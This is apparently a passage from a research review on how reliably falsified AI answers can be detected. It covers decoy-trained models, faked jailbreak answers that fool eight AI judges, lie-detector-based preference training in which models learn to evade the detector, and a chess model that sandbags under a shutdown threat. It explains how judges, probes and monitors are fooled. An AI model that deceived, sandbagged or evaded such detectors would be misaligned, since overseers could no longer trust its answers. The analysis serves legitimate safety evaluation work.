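The model in the last column of the train example answers 12:45 every time, so its disagreement score is 0. The model that can't add times also scores 0, as does a model that correctly answers 12:15 every time. C³ relies on the feigning model choosing its answer afresh for each version of the question. A model that has learned one false answer, or always follows a simple rule such as adding half an hour, doesn't do this.

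Russinovich's specification requires every decoy for a given answer to contain the same false value. Suppose a model gives that value 90% of the time, whatever the wording. The chance that three versions of the question all produce it is 73% (0.9³). If the model picked each time from ten equally likely wrong values, the chance of three matching answers would be 1% (0.1²). For someone choosing among repeated answers, as in *Fool's Gold*, agreement would favour the consistent decoy.

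The same training can remove the signal from token probabilities. Reducing the *L*(decoy) part of Russinovich's training objective raises the quantity that a detector based on ℓ would measure. If the training works, the false value is no longer an unlikely output. Falsified answers could even have higher token probabilities than genuine ones, in which case a detector that treated low probability as suspicious would do worse than guessing.

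The effect of training on stated belief is harder to predict. Asad and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on about 22,000 scenarios in which the target answer was the unethical option. Under the neutral instruction, the model's commitment rose by about 0.1 on DeceptionBench and MASK, while its belief hardly changed. This fine-tuning taught the model to prefer unethical choices, whereas the backdoor training taught models to give false answers to factual questions. The backdoored models rated their false answers much higher than did models that had only been told to lie. Decoy training is more like the backdoor training, so belief reports may be less useful against decoys than the results for instructed lies suggest. Asad and colleagues did not test models trained to manipulate their belief reports.

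A trained model can also hide its abilities from a broader investigation. Taylor and colleagues had a team of auditors look for sandbagging with a range of methods, some using only the models' outputs and others their internals. The auditors were unsuccessful overall, even once they could train the models.

In practice, a decoy-trained model may not be perfectly consistent. Russinovich's models changed more elements than the specification allowed, and he measured how often the answers were wrong, which does not show how often they gave the same false value. A model may also have learned to falsify a fact only when someone asks for it directly, so an observer could ask about things that depend on the fact. A model that gives Everest's height as 8,489 metres and K2's as 8,611, but also says that Everest is the highest mountain on Earth, has contradicted itself, even if it repeats 8,489 every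 time. At least one of those answers must be wrong, but the contradiction does not show which one, and a model that had made an honest error could contradict itself in the same way.

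## Can a careful reader or an AI judge tell?

A program can measure an answer's length, wording and confidence without understanding it. A careful reader or an AI judge can also consider whether the content makes sense. How much this helps depends on whether they are checking that the answer does what was requested or that it is correct.

### Compliance and correctness

An answer complies if it gives the kind of thing the request asked for, and it is correct if what it gives is true or works. The table shows five possible replies to a request for a white bread recipe.

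| Reply | Complies | Correct | What a reader needs to judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to help | No | Makes no claim | The reply |
| Gives a short history of bread | No | Yes | The reply and the request |
| Says to bake the loaf in moonlight | In form only | No | Everyday knowledge |
| Says to bake the loaf at 120°C | Yes | No | Knowledge of baking |
| Says to bake the loaf at 220°C | Yes | Yes | Knowledge of baking |

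Someone who has never baked can rule out the first three replies but can't choose between the last two. They can only judge by presentation, such as whether the recipe is specific, well organised and similar to other recipes, and a good decoy does as well as a genuine answer on all of these.

AI judges can have the same problem, and some scoring rules make it worse. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes the judge used in StrongREJECT, a common test of whether a jailbreak has worked. The judge scores whether the model refused and how specific and convincing the answer is. A recipe that says 120°C is as specific as one that says 220°C, and to most readers as convincing.

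Even a reader who knows the subject can be misled by a good argument. In *An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception*, Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse (2024) had GPT-3.5 and three Llama 2 models, all long since superseded, judge whether answers to exam questions were right. The models then judged the answers again after reading an explanation that argued for the wrong verdict. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from nearly 70% to about 20%, well below the 50% it would have got by guessing. More capable models were only slightly harder to mislead.

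A bare assertion that an answer was correct or incorrect misled the smallest Llama model very often but misled GPT-3.5 much less often, so the content of the explanations probably influenced GPT-3.5. However, every explanation in the experiment was misleading, so the results show how easily an argument swayed these models, but not whether they could tell a misleading explanation from an honest one.

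### Eight judges that accepted the fakes

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports a much broader test of AI judges. Panfilov and colleagues had already measured how often models choose to fake an answer when they could also refuse or comply. To measure how well models can fake, they told more than 80 models to answer harmful requests with responses that looked harmful but were safe and deliberately flawed.

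Some models refused anyway. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to remove the refusals, including replies that gave only general background, such as the history of the subject. Eight established judges then scored the remaining answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Six are models trained for the task, and the other two, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, are instructions that the researchers gave to GPT-5-mini. The table shows the average scores for four models' fake answers.

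| Judge | Kimi-K2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| HarmBench | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| WildGuard | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| JailJudge | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| HarmScore | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| LlamaGuard | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

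StrongREJECT and HarmScore should have done best, because their designers wanted to separate compliance from accuracy. Both still gave high scores to fake answers from three of these models, including Qwen3-4B, which is far smaller than the leading models. Panfilov and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that models may be better at writing harmful instructions than at refuting them. That would help explain why GPT-5-mini missed so many of the flaws.

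Scores generally rose with a model's capability, which the researchers take as a sign that more capable models are better at faking. But weaker models write worse answers of every kind, so a genuine answer from Gemma-7B might also have scored lower than one from Kimi-K2. GPT-5 was an exception, with an average score of only 0.15. Its StrongREJECT scores varied greatly between runs, probably because it refused most requests and left few answers to score.

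LlamaGuard gave the fakes the lowest scores overall of the eight judges, but this does not show that it is the best at telling them from genuine answers. Panfilov and colleagues attribute the low scores to its known bias against labelling answers harmful, which leads it to miss an exceptionally large share of harmful answers. A judge that labelled 40% of all answers harmful at random would correctly clear 60% of the fakes, but it would also clear 60% of the genuine answers, giving it an AUROC of 0.5. A judge that called everything harmless would be right about every fake but could not separate the fakes from the genuine answers.

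High scores for fakes are ambiguous for a similar reason. The judges scored no genuine answers, so the experiment can't provide an AUROC. If a judge gave every fake 0.95 and every genuine answer 0.99, all the fakes would count as successful jailbreaks, but the scores would still separate the two groups perfectly.

The experiment therefore supports the claim that standard judges count fakes as successful jailbreaks, which makes evaluators' reported success rates too high. The experiment does not establish the paper's stronger claim that the fakes "appear indistinguishable from genuinely harmful ones".

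Some of the high scores may have been right, because a model that tried to put a flaw in its answer and failed would have written a genuinely harmful one. Probes classed over 99% of the fakes from three open models as dishonest, but a model can intend to deceive and still give instructions that work. The researchers had no answer key, and they note that checking jailbreak answers typically requires human experts.

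Some flaws are much easier to check than others. In one of the paper's examples, QwQ-32B described how to make two chemicals that do not exist. A reader who knew no chemistry could discover this by searching for their names. A wrong quantity of a real ingredient would be harder to catch, since searching for the ingredient would only confirm that it exists.

A better test would give a judge one genuine and one falsified answer to the same question and ask it to pick the genuine one. Researchers could use cooking or car repair, where they can verify the answers and none of the text is hazardous. The result would be directly comparable with the AUROC of 0.557 for length and style.

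The closest existing evidence comes from *Fool's Gold*, in which an expert checked answers that a judge had screened for fatal flaws rather than for compliance. The expert found such flaws much more often in the answers the judge had flagged than in those it had passed. The judge's verdicts were therefore related to correctness, but a pass was weak evidence that a procedure would work.

### When people noticed what the judges missed

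Human readers did better than AI judges in *Training with Honeypots*. The hate mail answer from Pandey and colleagues, which included invisible stamps and a letter posted to the wind, fooled four AI judges (StrongREJECT, HarmBench, JailJudge and WildGuard) but not a human reader. Panfilov's experiment also included these four among its judges.

The judges fail on honeypots partly because of how the researchers made those answers. According to the paper's abstract, honeypots are answers that automated judges frequently flag as harmful but that have little practical value. The judges' error rate on honeypots therefore can't be used to estimate their error rate on ordinary answers.

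People's success at spotting nonsense also doesn't carry over to decoys like Russinovich's. Everyday knowledge is enough to reject the claim that the wind delivers mail, but an oven temperature of 120°C doesn't look absurd to someone who has never baked. A reader can catch every nonsensical answer and still do no better than guessing on subtle errors.

The same applies to AI judges. Pandey and colleagues conclude that cheap judges are fast but inaccurate, while large ones are accurate but too slow. A larger judge may well recognise that invisible stamps are nonsense, but to catch a subtle error it would also need to know the right value and compare the answer with it. Size may help it know the value, but a judge told to assess only compliance has no reason to make the comparison.

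The human annotators found that honeypot training made answers less actionable, but this finding also describes the answers only as a group. An earlier workshop version of the paper described the intended answers as "low-utility, non-actionable", while the later abstract calls them "reduced-actionability". The later wording is weaker, since an answer can be less actionable than another and still contain steps that work. Someone with a single answer still has to find out which of its steps, if any, are right.

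### Guessing the request from the answer

Judges also make mistakes about whether a model complied with a request. In an example from Davis and colleagues, a model was asked for an advertisement that would persuade children to eat laundry detergent, and it instead warned parents to keep detergent away from children. A simple program that looks for standard refusal phrases found none and recorded a successful jailbreak.

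Language-model judges can disagree widely. Davis and colleagues asked three small models whether answers complied with the requests. The measured success rate of one automated jailbreak was 6% with one judge and 88% with another.

Their alternative is the "semantic reconstruction game", which asks what request an answer would fulfil. For a bread recipe, it would work like this:

1. A model reads the answer without seeing the request and writes the request that it seems to fulfil, such as "how to bake white bread". It ignores anything that the answer only repeats or declines to provide. If nothing is left, the game ends and the answer counts as a failed jailbreak.
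2. A model writes five requests that resemble the original but ask for something different, such as "how to store white bread". The paper calls these "decoys", but they are alternative questions, not false answers.
3. A model compares the reconstructed request with each alternative in turn. It sees the original request and the two candidates in random order, and picks the candidate that asks for the same thing as the original, or neither.
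4. If the reconstruction wins at least three of the five comparisons, the answer counts as a successful jailbreak.

With this method, the success rate of the same jailbreak ranged only from 36% to 48% across the three models.

Davis and colleagues compared the game with human labels on six kinds of reply. The table gives the average error for the game, for the StrongREJECT instructions and for a judge that answers only yes or no. Error ranges from 0 (perfect agreement with the human labels) to 1 (complete disagreement).

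| Kind of reply | Reconstruction game | StrongREJECT | Yes-or-no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| General refusal | 0.000 | 0.293 | 0.137 |
| Refusal specific to the request | 0.012 | 0.304 | 0.078 |
| Refusal with a safe alternative | 0.011 | 0.302 | 0.088 |
| Incoherent reply | 0.065 | 0.305 | 0.000 |
| Incomplete answer | 0.519 | 0.666 | 0.575 |
| Substantive answer | 0.425 | 0.633 | 0.621 |

The game hardly ever classified a refusal as a successful jailbreak, but it often missed replies that fulfilled the request. On two larger sets of human-labelled answers, it missed between 29% and 61% of the successful jailbreaks, depending on the model and the set, and wrongly counted 5–11% of the other replies as successes. The researchers accept the misses in order to avoid false alarms. Most misses occur because an answer can fulfil a request without containing enough information to reconstruct the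 request. All three models were small, and larger ones might do better.

The yes-or-no judge did better than the game only on incoherent replies, because garbled text sometimes still reveals what the user asked for. The hate mail answer might cause the same mistake, because its instructions are absurd but still recognisably about writing and sending hate mail.

The game would almost certainly fail to detect a false detail in an otherwise good answer. The model that reconstructs the request is instructed not to use outside knowledge, so it has no basis for marking 120°C as wrong. It would write "how to bake white bread" for both the false recipe and the true one, and both would win their comparisons.

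The paper's own mathematics leads to the same conclusion. Let φ be the share of replies that really fulfil the request, and *r* the share from which the model reconstructs the right request, after a correction for mistakes in the comparisons. Let α be the highest rate at which fulfilling replies hide the request, and β the highest rate at which other replies reveal it. Then

(*r* − β)/(1 − β) ≤ φ ≤ *r*/(1 − α)

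When most failed replies are refusals, β is close to zero. With β = 0.01, α = 0.40 and *r* = 0.30, the true success rate must be between 29% and 50%, which is a rough but useful estimate.

Now suppose that only a correct answer counts as fulfilling the request, and that the replies are all bread recipes, some with a false temperature. The false recipes reveal the request as often as the true ones do. If both reveal it 95% of the time, then *r* = 0.95, β = 0.95 and α = 0.05, and the formula gives

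0 ≤ φ ≤ 1

The game would produce the same result whether every recipe worked or none did.

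## When is an oracle needed to exploit a weak signal?

A beginner who doesn't know whether to bake bread at 120°C or 220°C could ask a baker, look in a cookbook or bake a loaf. Each of these is an oracle. Depending on what it provides, an oracle can make a weak signal useful or unnecessary.

### Labelling, checking and supplying

| Kind of oracle | Example for Everest's height | What its user can do |
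|---|---|---|
| Labels past answers | A geographer has marked a model's old answers about other mountains as right or wrong | Train a detector on the marked answers and apply it to the one about Everest |
| Checks a candidate | A geographer will confirm or reject 8,489 metres, but won't give the right height | Reject the answer and try another |
| Supplies the value | An atlas | Ignore the model |

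Surface features are useful mainly to someone who has labels for past answers. None of the labels are about Everest, but they may show that this model's answers tend to be longer when it gives a false height, which helps if the pattern also holds for Everest.

A checker can replace a supplier if there are few candidates and each check takes little effort. If the height must be one of ten values, nine checks are always enough. The number of checks needed also depends on how much of the answer each one covers. Suppose a recipe has five critical elements with four plausible values each. If a baker judges each value separately, at most 20 checks settle the whole recipe. A test loaf shows only whether the whole combination worked, and there are 1,024 combinations (4⁵). Neither kind of check can identify a right value that is missing from the list.

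In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich similarly distinguishes among an attacker with no verified values, one who can check values the model proposes, and one with an outside source of correct values. His main claims concern attackers without such a source, and he measures how much checking helps them.

### Why unlabelled answers are not enough

Suppose someone has 1,000 answers from a model and no oracle. Half are around 400 words long and half are around 600, with a standard deviation of 100 words in each group. One group may consist mostly of decoys, but the collection would look the same whether the decoys were the long answers or the short ones. With more answers, they could estimate the lengths in each group more precisely, but they still couldn't tell which group was mostly decoys.

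Statisticians study this problem as semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* (Dan, Leqi and colleagues, 2018) divides it into two steps. Unlabelled examples can reveal the groups, but matching each group to a class requires labelled examples.

When the groups are distinct, a few labels are enough. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey, describes Castelli and Cover's classic result that once the unlabelled data have fixed the two groups, there are only two ways to name them, and the extra error from choosing between them falls exponentially with the number of labels. In the example, an oracle could label a few answers at random. A decoy longer than 500 words, or a genuine answer shorter than that, would count as a vote for "decoys are longer". If decoys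 really are longer, each vote is right 84% of the time. One label would then give the wrong direction 16% of the time, the majority of five 3%, and the majority of eleven 0.4%.

This assumes that the groups correspond to true and false answers, but they might instead correspond to questions about bread and soup. Dan and colleagues allow for groups that match the classes imperfectly, but their guarantee for majority voting requires each group to contain more of its own class than of any other. If both groups contain the same mixture of decoys and genuine answers, length can't help distinguish them, however many labels are available.

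An evaluator may also need to separate deliberate errors, honest errors and correct answers. Dan and colleagues compare naming several groups to collecting a full set of coupons. Even if the three groups were equally common and didn't overlap, the evaluator would need 5.5 random labels on average to see each group at least once, compared with three labels for two groups.

Prior knowledge can replace the labels. Someone who knows that 90% of the answers are decoys, and sees one large group and one small one, can infer that the large group is probably the decoys. Knowing the typical lengths helps even more. According to *Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020), when the distribution for each class is known and only the proportions are missing, unlabelled and labelled data improve the estimate at the same rate, apart from a constant factor. If decoys average 520 words and genuine answers 500, we can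 work out without checking any answers that a collection averaging 518 words is about 90% decoys. With a standard deviation of 100 words, it would take about 9,600 answers to estimate the proportion to within 10 percentage points.

Logic can sometimes settle the direction too. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) presents CCS, a method that sorts yes-or-no answers into two clusters without labels but doesn't identify which cluster is true. The paper describes a way to identify it that should work in principle. "Everest is higher than K2" and "K2 is higher than Everest" should fall into different clusters. The claim that both are true must be false, so whichever cluster it falls into is the false one. This only works if the clusters track truth. It wouldn't work if they tracked length, because joining two statements makes a longer one whether they are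 true or false.

When the signal is weak, falsified and genuine answers don't form two visible groups. Two bell curves of equal size and width form separate peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC above 0.921. At 0.557, the best result in Russinovich's audit of length and style, the curves merge into a single hump. If 10% of the answers are genuine, the hump is very slightly lopsided, but an 80% chance of detecting this would require about 130 million answers. Real answer lengths are lopsided for many other reasons, so in practice nobody could identify the two groups from unlabelled answers.

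### What labels are worth when the tell is weak

If the scores form bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.557 puts the two averages only *d* ≈ 0.20 standard deviations apart. Suppose an observer already knows that length is the feature to use, but not whether decoys are longer or shorter. With *n* labelled answers from each class, the observer compares the two average lengths and gets the direction right with probability

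Φ(*d* × √(*n*/2))

With one answer from each class, this is 55.7%, the same as the AUROC. It rises to about 67% with ten and 84% with fifty. Reaching 95% takes

*n* = 2 × (1.645/*d*)² ≈ 130

answers from each class. The table shows how this number falls as the tell gets stronger. The last column shows what the observer gains from knowing the direction. It assumes that 10% of all answers are genuine and that the observer keeps the most promising tenth.

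| AUROC | Distance *d* | Labels needed per class | Genuine share of the answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.557 | 0.20 | about 130 | 13.5% |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | about 42 | 17% |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | about 10 | 26% |
| 0.927 | 2.06 | 2 | 63% |

In the first row, an observer who starts with 1,000 answers keeps 100, of which 13 or 14 are genuine, and discards the other 86 or so genuine answers. A stricter filter barely helps, since even the most promising 1% would be only about 16% genuine. If the observer has the direction backwards, the share falls to about 7%. Someone who guesses the direction therefore gets about 10% on average, the same as without a filter.

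Knowledge from other models could help an observer guess the direction of the length difference, but falsified answers are longer than genuine ones in some models and shorter in others. An observer who is 70% sure of the direction can expect a share of about 11.6%.

An observer who doesn't know which feature to use needs more than 130 labels per class. If the observer measures 15 independent features and the same total signal lies somewhere among them, a simple detector trained on 130 labels per class would have an AUROC of only about 0.52 on new answers. Reaching 0.55 would take roughly 2,400 labels per class. This is one reason an audit like Russinovich's needs thousands of labelled answers.

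The figure may be too high for an observer with very accurate labels. Russinovich's audit relied on an AI judge that made many mistakes. If those mistakes were unrelated to wording, the true AUROC could be about 0.63. About 25 accurate labels per class would then be enough to learn the direction, and about 19% of the most promising tenth of answers would be genuine, which is still a poor yield for anyone who intends to act on them.

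### Selection and checking in *Fool's Gold*

Russinovich measured how much an attacker gains by using surface signals to choose among answers. He calls this gain attacker utility and set a limit of 0.05 on it in advance. He doesn't give a formula for it, but in his selection tests, a choice succeeds if the judge finds no fatal flaw in the chosen answer. If utility is measured as a change in that success rate, a gain of 0.05 means five more successes per hundred questions.

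Flags for known tells, which require no oracle, gained at most 0.023, while the classifier trained on oracle labels gained 0.063.

The bell-curve model predicts gains of about this size. With an AUROC of 0.557, choosing the most promising of four independent answers would add about 2 percentage points if 10% of answers were sound and about 5 points if half were. The labels raised the gain, as expected from the direction argument, but the tell was too weak to make it large.

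Russinovich also tested ways of choosing that don't depend on surface features. On Qwen3-14B, he gave each method the same four answers and compared taking one blindly, taking the one that agreed best with the others, and asking another AI model to choose. No method without an oracle succeeded more than 18% of the time, and choosing by agreement did no better than choosing blindly. On models without decoy training, the success rates were 78–98%, so the methods themselves were sound.

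Even an oracle that picked the best of the four answers succeeded only 16–27% of the time, because for most questions, all four had a fatal flaw.

An oracle that could check individual elements made a much larger difference. In this test, the attacker had 64 answers to each question and could combine elements from different answers. To succeed, the attacker had to produce a complete answer with every critical element correct, a stricter standard than having no fatal flaw.

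| Share of critical elements the oracle could check | Complete correct answers, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2% |
| Half | 16.1% |
| All | 41.7% |

Checking the first half of the elements added about 12 points and checking the second half added about 26, as expected when a single wrong element makes the whole answer wrong. Partial checking can also create false confidence. With a quarter of the elements checked, about one in five answers the attacker accepted still contained an error.

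Checking everything succeeded on only 10 of the 24 questions (41.7%), because the checker could only test values that the model had proposed. For 20 of 100 elements, none of the 64 answers contained a correct value. If each element had an independent 80% chance of appearing correctly at least once, a procedure with four elements would be fully recoverable 41% of the time (0.8⁴), close to the measured rate. With so few questions, that rate is imprecise, and its 95% interval runs from about 25% to 61%.

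These results apply to the model that resisted best. On some other models, agreement across many answers recovered far more correct procedures, even without an oracle.

Judging by these figures, the kind of oracle matters more than whether the attacker has one. Labels for training a surface detector improved selection by about 6 points at most, while the ability to check every element raised the rate of complete answers by more than 37 points. The two tests measured success differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

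### Why check the surface if you can check the answer?

A tell is pointless for someone who wants a single reliable answer, because anyone who can label answers can also check them. If 10% of answers are genuine, a person who checks them one at a time will find a genuine one after ten checks on average. Learning the direction of a tell with an AUROC of 0.557 would take about 730 checks, because genuine answers are rare and the observer needs enough of both kinds. The observer would find about 73 genuine answers during those checks.

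The tell is worth learning for an observer who wants many genuine answers. Once the observer knows its direction, filtering reduces the average number of checks per genuine answer from 10 to 7.4. Collecting 1,000 genuine answers would take 10,000 checks without the tell and about 7,600 with it, including the 730 used to learn its direction, a reduction of 24%. The observer would also have to generate nearly 60,000 extra answers, but a machine can do that easily.

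Even this saving requires a detector trained on the verified labels to work on answers that nobody has checked. Someone who wants to know how to do one particular thing has to choose among answers to the same question, and a detector that has learned only which topics a model falsifies can't help with that. The probes Russinovich trained to identify decoys within a single prompt performed close to chance.

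A tell is therefore useful only when it can be learned from few labels, checking answers directly takes a lot of work, and the labels are still informative about new answers. These conditions fit a developer who has to screen hundreds of thousands of answers better than they fit an attacker who needs a few.

### Sending expensive review where a detector fires

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Rushed or inexpert labellers may prefer a convincing lie to an unwelcome truth, and the model then learns to lie convincingly. Experts would catch more of the lies, but having them review everything is too expensive. Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD) is a method for developers in this position.

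Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, describe how SOLiD divides the work:

1. Experts label a small sample of answers as truthful or deceptive.
2. The developer trains a lie detector on the sample.
3. The detector scores all the remaining answers. Those it flags go to experts, and the rest go to cheap labellers.
4. The developer trains the model on the combined judgements.

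The detector is a probe that reads the model's activations, so its signal is much stronger than any surface tell discussed so far, with an AUROC above 0.98 on the data used in these studies. SOLiD is still a useful test of the economics of labeling, because it uses a few expensive labels to decide where to use the rest.

Cundy and Gleave tested it on DolusChat, a collection of about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. In one example, an app's records show that it recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

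The labellers were simulated. The reward was 2 for a lie that the detector missed, 1 for a truthful answer, and −1 for a lie that the detector caught. A standard formula converted these rewards into choice probabilities, so a labeller preferred a missed lie to the truth 73% of the time and a caught lie to the truth about 12% of the time.

#### When the detector saves labels

Cundy and Gleave also calculated how many expert labels SOLiD needs:

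*m* = *n*(train)/*f* + *n*(total) × [TPR × *f* + FPR × (1 − *f*)]

Here *f* is the share of answers that are lies, *n*(train) is the number of lies needed to train the detector, and *n*(total) is the number of answers to screen. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of lies that the detector catches. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of truthful answers that it wrongly flags. The first term covers finding enough lies for training, and the second covers reviewing the flagged answers.

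The alternative is to have experts label the same number of answers, chosen at random. The table compares the two approaches for 120,000 answers and a detector that catches 80% of lies. The last two columns show the average reward for a lie. A truthful answer earns 1, so an average above 1 favors lying.

| Share of lies | Lies used for training | False positive rate | Expert labels | Reward for a lie, SOLiD | Reward for a lie, random checks |
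|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 1% | 54,600 | −0.4 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 1% | 40,680 | −0.4 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 300 | 5% | 18,000 | −0.4 | 1.55 |

The figures for random checks come from the paper's formula. The values printed in the paper are lower (−0.29, 0.24 and 1.475). With either set, the last row is the only one where SOLiD discourages lying while random checks reward it.

SOLiD has the clearest advantage when lies are rare and the detector needs few labels to train. In the second row, 30,000 of the 40,680 expert labels go to finding lies for the training sample. The detector in the third row needs a tenth as many lies for training and gives five times as many false alarms, yet it cuts the total number of labels by more than half. A developer may therefore need fewer labels overall with a less accurate detector that takes fewer to train.

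By the same formula, a weak surface tell would save few expert labels. A detector with an AUROC of 0.557 would have to flag about 74% of truthful answers to catch 80% of lies. If 10% of the 120,000 answers were lies and learning the direction took 130 lies, experts would have to label about 90,700 answers. Random checks would catch the same share of lies with 96,000 labels, so the tell would save about 6%, compared with 81% for the detector in the last row of the table.

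#### What happened when models trained on the labels

These calculations assume that the model doesn't adapt to the detector, but training rewards lies that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave first trained models with GRPO, a method in which a model generates several answers and learns from their scores. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, the trained models gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. When it caught over 90%, the models were mostly honest.

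Models trained with DPO on fixed pairs of answers stayed below 25% deception at realistic detection rates. The researchers suggest that a model trained with GRPO can learn which of its lies get high scores, while one trained with DPO has little chance to experiment. A stronger penalty for moving away from an honest starting model also reduced deception under GRPO.

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether SOLiD still works on larger models. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, the share of answers that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% for a 405-billion-parameter one. The trend held when the detector caught at least 80% of lies, though the researchers ran few experiments at the largest size.

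A rate of 14% is still high for a detector that caught 99% of lies in the labelled data. By the end of training, the lies it could catch had become rare, so most of the remaining ones were of a kind it misses. A detector's accuracy on old answers can therefore overstate its accuracy after a model has trained on its classifications.

Cundy and Gleave also tested SOLiD-Defer, a version of SOLiD that rejects every flagged answer without asking an expert, so it needs no expert labels after the initial training sample. It performed about as well as SOLiD, with roughly 10–20% undetected deception when the detector caught at least 90% of lies. In their main setting, it would use 48,600 fewer expert labels.

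The savings depend on how closely the detector's training examples resemble the answers it screens. In a June 2026 summary of the work, Hollinsworth and colleagues compare detectors trained on DolusChat with detectors trained on other collections, all set to catch 90% of the lies in DolusChat. Training on the other collections raised false alarms from 0.3% of truthful answers to between 3.7% and 14% for Llama, and from 1.9% to between 43% and 67% for Qwen. If 10% of answers were lies, the share of Qwen's answers sent to experts would rise from about 11% to between 48% and 69%.

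DolusChat is also an easy case for an expert, because every lie contradicts something earlier in the conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that an AI monitor reading the text would spot these lies more easily than the probes do. A developer with such a monitor wouldn't need the probe. SOLiD would be more valuable for lies that depend on hidden information, but neither study tested those.

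### Is an attacker without labels realistic?

Russinovich excludes attackers who hold independent, verified answers, arguing that they already have what his defence withholds. This is reasonable for an attacker with a full set of correct answers. It is also reasonable for a novice who depends on the model for everything and would need a slow and costly experiment to check each answer.

Many people fall between these extremes. Someone with some training in a field may be able to check only a few elements of an answer, so the 16.1% rate with half the elements checked is probably more informative than either end of the range. Russinovich found that information from an independent source could undo much of the defence even when nobody had checked it item by item.

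What one person learns from labels can also help others. The direction of a single tell, such as whether falsified answers are longer or shorter, is one bit of information. Everyone who has the same altered model faces the same tell, so one expert who published its direction would reveal it to all of them. With honeywords, learning which password is real for one user doesn't reveal it for another. A developer who uses decoys should therefore assume that any direction an expert could learn will become public, and judge the defence by the 0.063 measured with labels as well as the 0.023 measured without them.

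An attacker might not need labels if the signal is strong enough. On Qwen3-14B, a readout of the model's activations separated flawed answers from sound ones with an AUROC of 0.89–0.92, using no labels and only a general assumption about where to look. Without that assumption, selection reached only 0.57–0.67, so prior knowledge had substituted for labels. Filtering with activations still discarded about seven answers in eight, and it could not supply correct values that the model had never produced.

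Surface features distinguish falsified answers from genuine ones only weakly, even for an attacker who has verified labels. Assuming that attackers have no labels therefore matters much less for this signal than for the claim that they can't recover correct answers, which depends on how much they can check.

Evaluators with an answer key can label thousands of answers as right or wrong with almost no effort. But to label whether an answer was deliberately falsified, they generally have to use models that researchers have told or trained to falsify, and then hope that a detector trained on those models will recognise falsified answers from other models.

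## Do detectors trained on known falsehoods recognise new ones?

A detector trained on an oracle's labels is useful only if it also works on unchecked answers, which may contain a different kind of falsehood. Suppose an evaluator trains a detector on answers from a model that pretends to be bad at chess. The detector may learn something general about falsified answers, or it may learn only that claims of weakness are suspicious. It would do well on more chess answers either way, so the evaluator has to test it on another kind of falsehood, such as a false explanation of why a company recalled a product.

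### Training on half the lies

Hopkins and colleagues tested this on about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families, collected in 12 settings designed to put models under pressure to lie. In one setting, the prompt threatened a chess-playing model with permanent shutdown if its rating rose above 1,200. In another, worked examples taught a model that a star marks the correct option, and the model chose a starred wrong option but justified it on other grounds. Other models played a press officer who blames a drug recall on faulty packaging instead of contamination, or dropped a correct answer to agree with the user.

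Earlier detectors had often failed on new kinds of lie. One possible reason was that their training examples contained lies the model hadn't written itself, so Hopkins and colleagues used lies the models had produced. They fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 family to read a transcript and answer a question such as "Did you lie?" with yes or no. They trained the detectors on about 5,000 examples at a time from half of the lie types and tested them on the other half.

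Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar types of lies, but on new types it levelled off at 0.70–0.75. If the scores for lies and for honest answers form bell curves of equal width, an evaluator who accepts false alarms on 5% of honest answers would catch about 75% of the familiar lies and 18–24% of the new ones.

More labels of the same sort would probably not close the gap. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples, and training on a more varied mixture of lies did not help with the new types either.

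Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity between two settings predicted transfer between them better than their own categories of lie did. A detector trained on models that denied being able to do an ASCII task also recognised deliberately bad chess, which involves a similar claim of weakness. Detectors trained on factual lies did not recognise lies told in a role, such as the press officer's.

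The labels may explain part of the 0.95 score. GPT-5 made the final labels, changing about a quarter of the original ones, and it agreed with a researcher on 53 of the 65 examples (82%) that both labelled. If the other 18% were random mistakes by GPT-5, spread evenly over lies and honest answers, even a perfect detector would score only about 0.82 (0.5 + 0.64 × 0.5). The higher score suggests that the mistakes follow patterns, which a detector can learn in one setting but can't use in another. But the sample was small, and the researcher may have made some of the mistakes.

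### Asking the model instead of training it

On new kinds of lie, the trained detectors barely beat the same models without training. Hopkins and colleagues also gave untrained models a transcript and asked whether it contained a lie. Gemma-3-27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the lie and the wording of the question. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored 0.98 to 0.99. Some transcripts included an instruction to lie, which makes those transcripts easy to judge.

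Models did better when asked about "the AI in this conversation" than when asked about themselves. The researchers suggest that a model playing a role avoids breaking character. Another possibility is that, in the setting with the stars, the process that writes the explanation has no information about the star's effect on the choice. The model would then be making up a plausible reason rather than concealing the real one, and training could not teach it to report a cause it can't observe.

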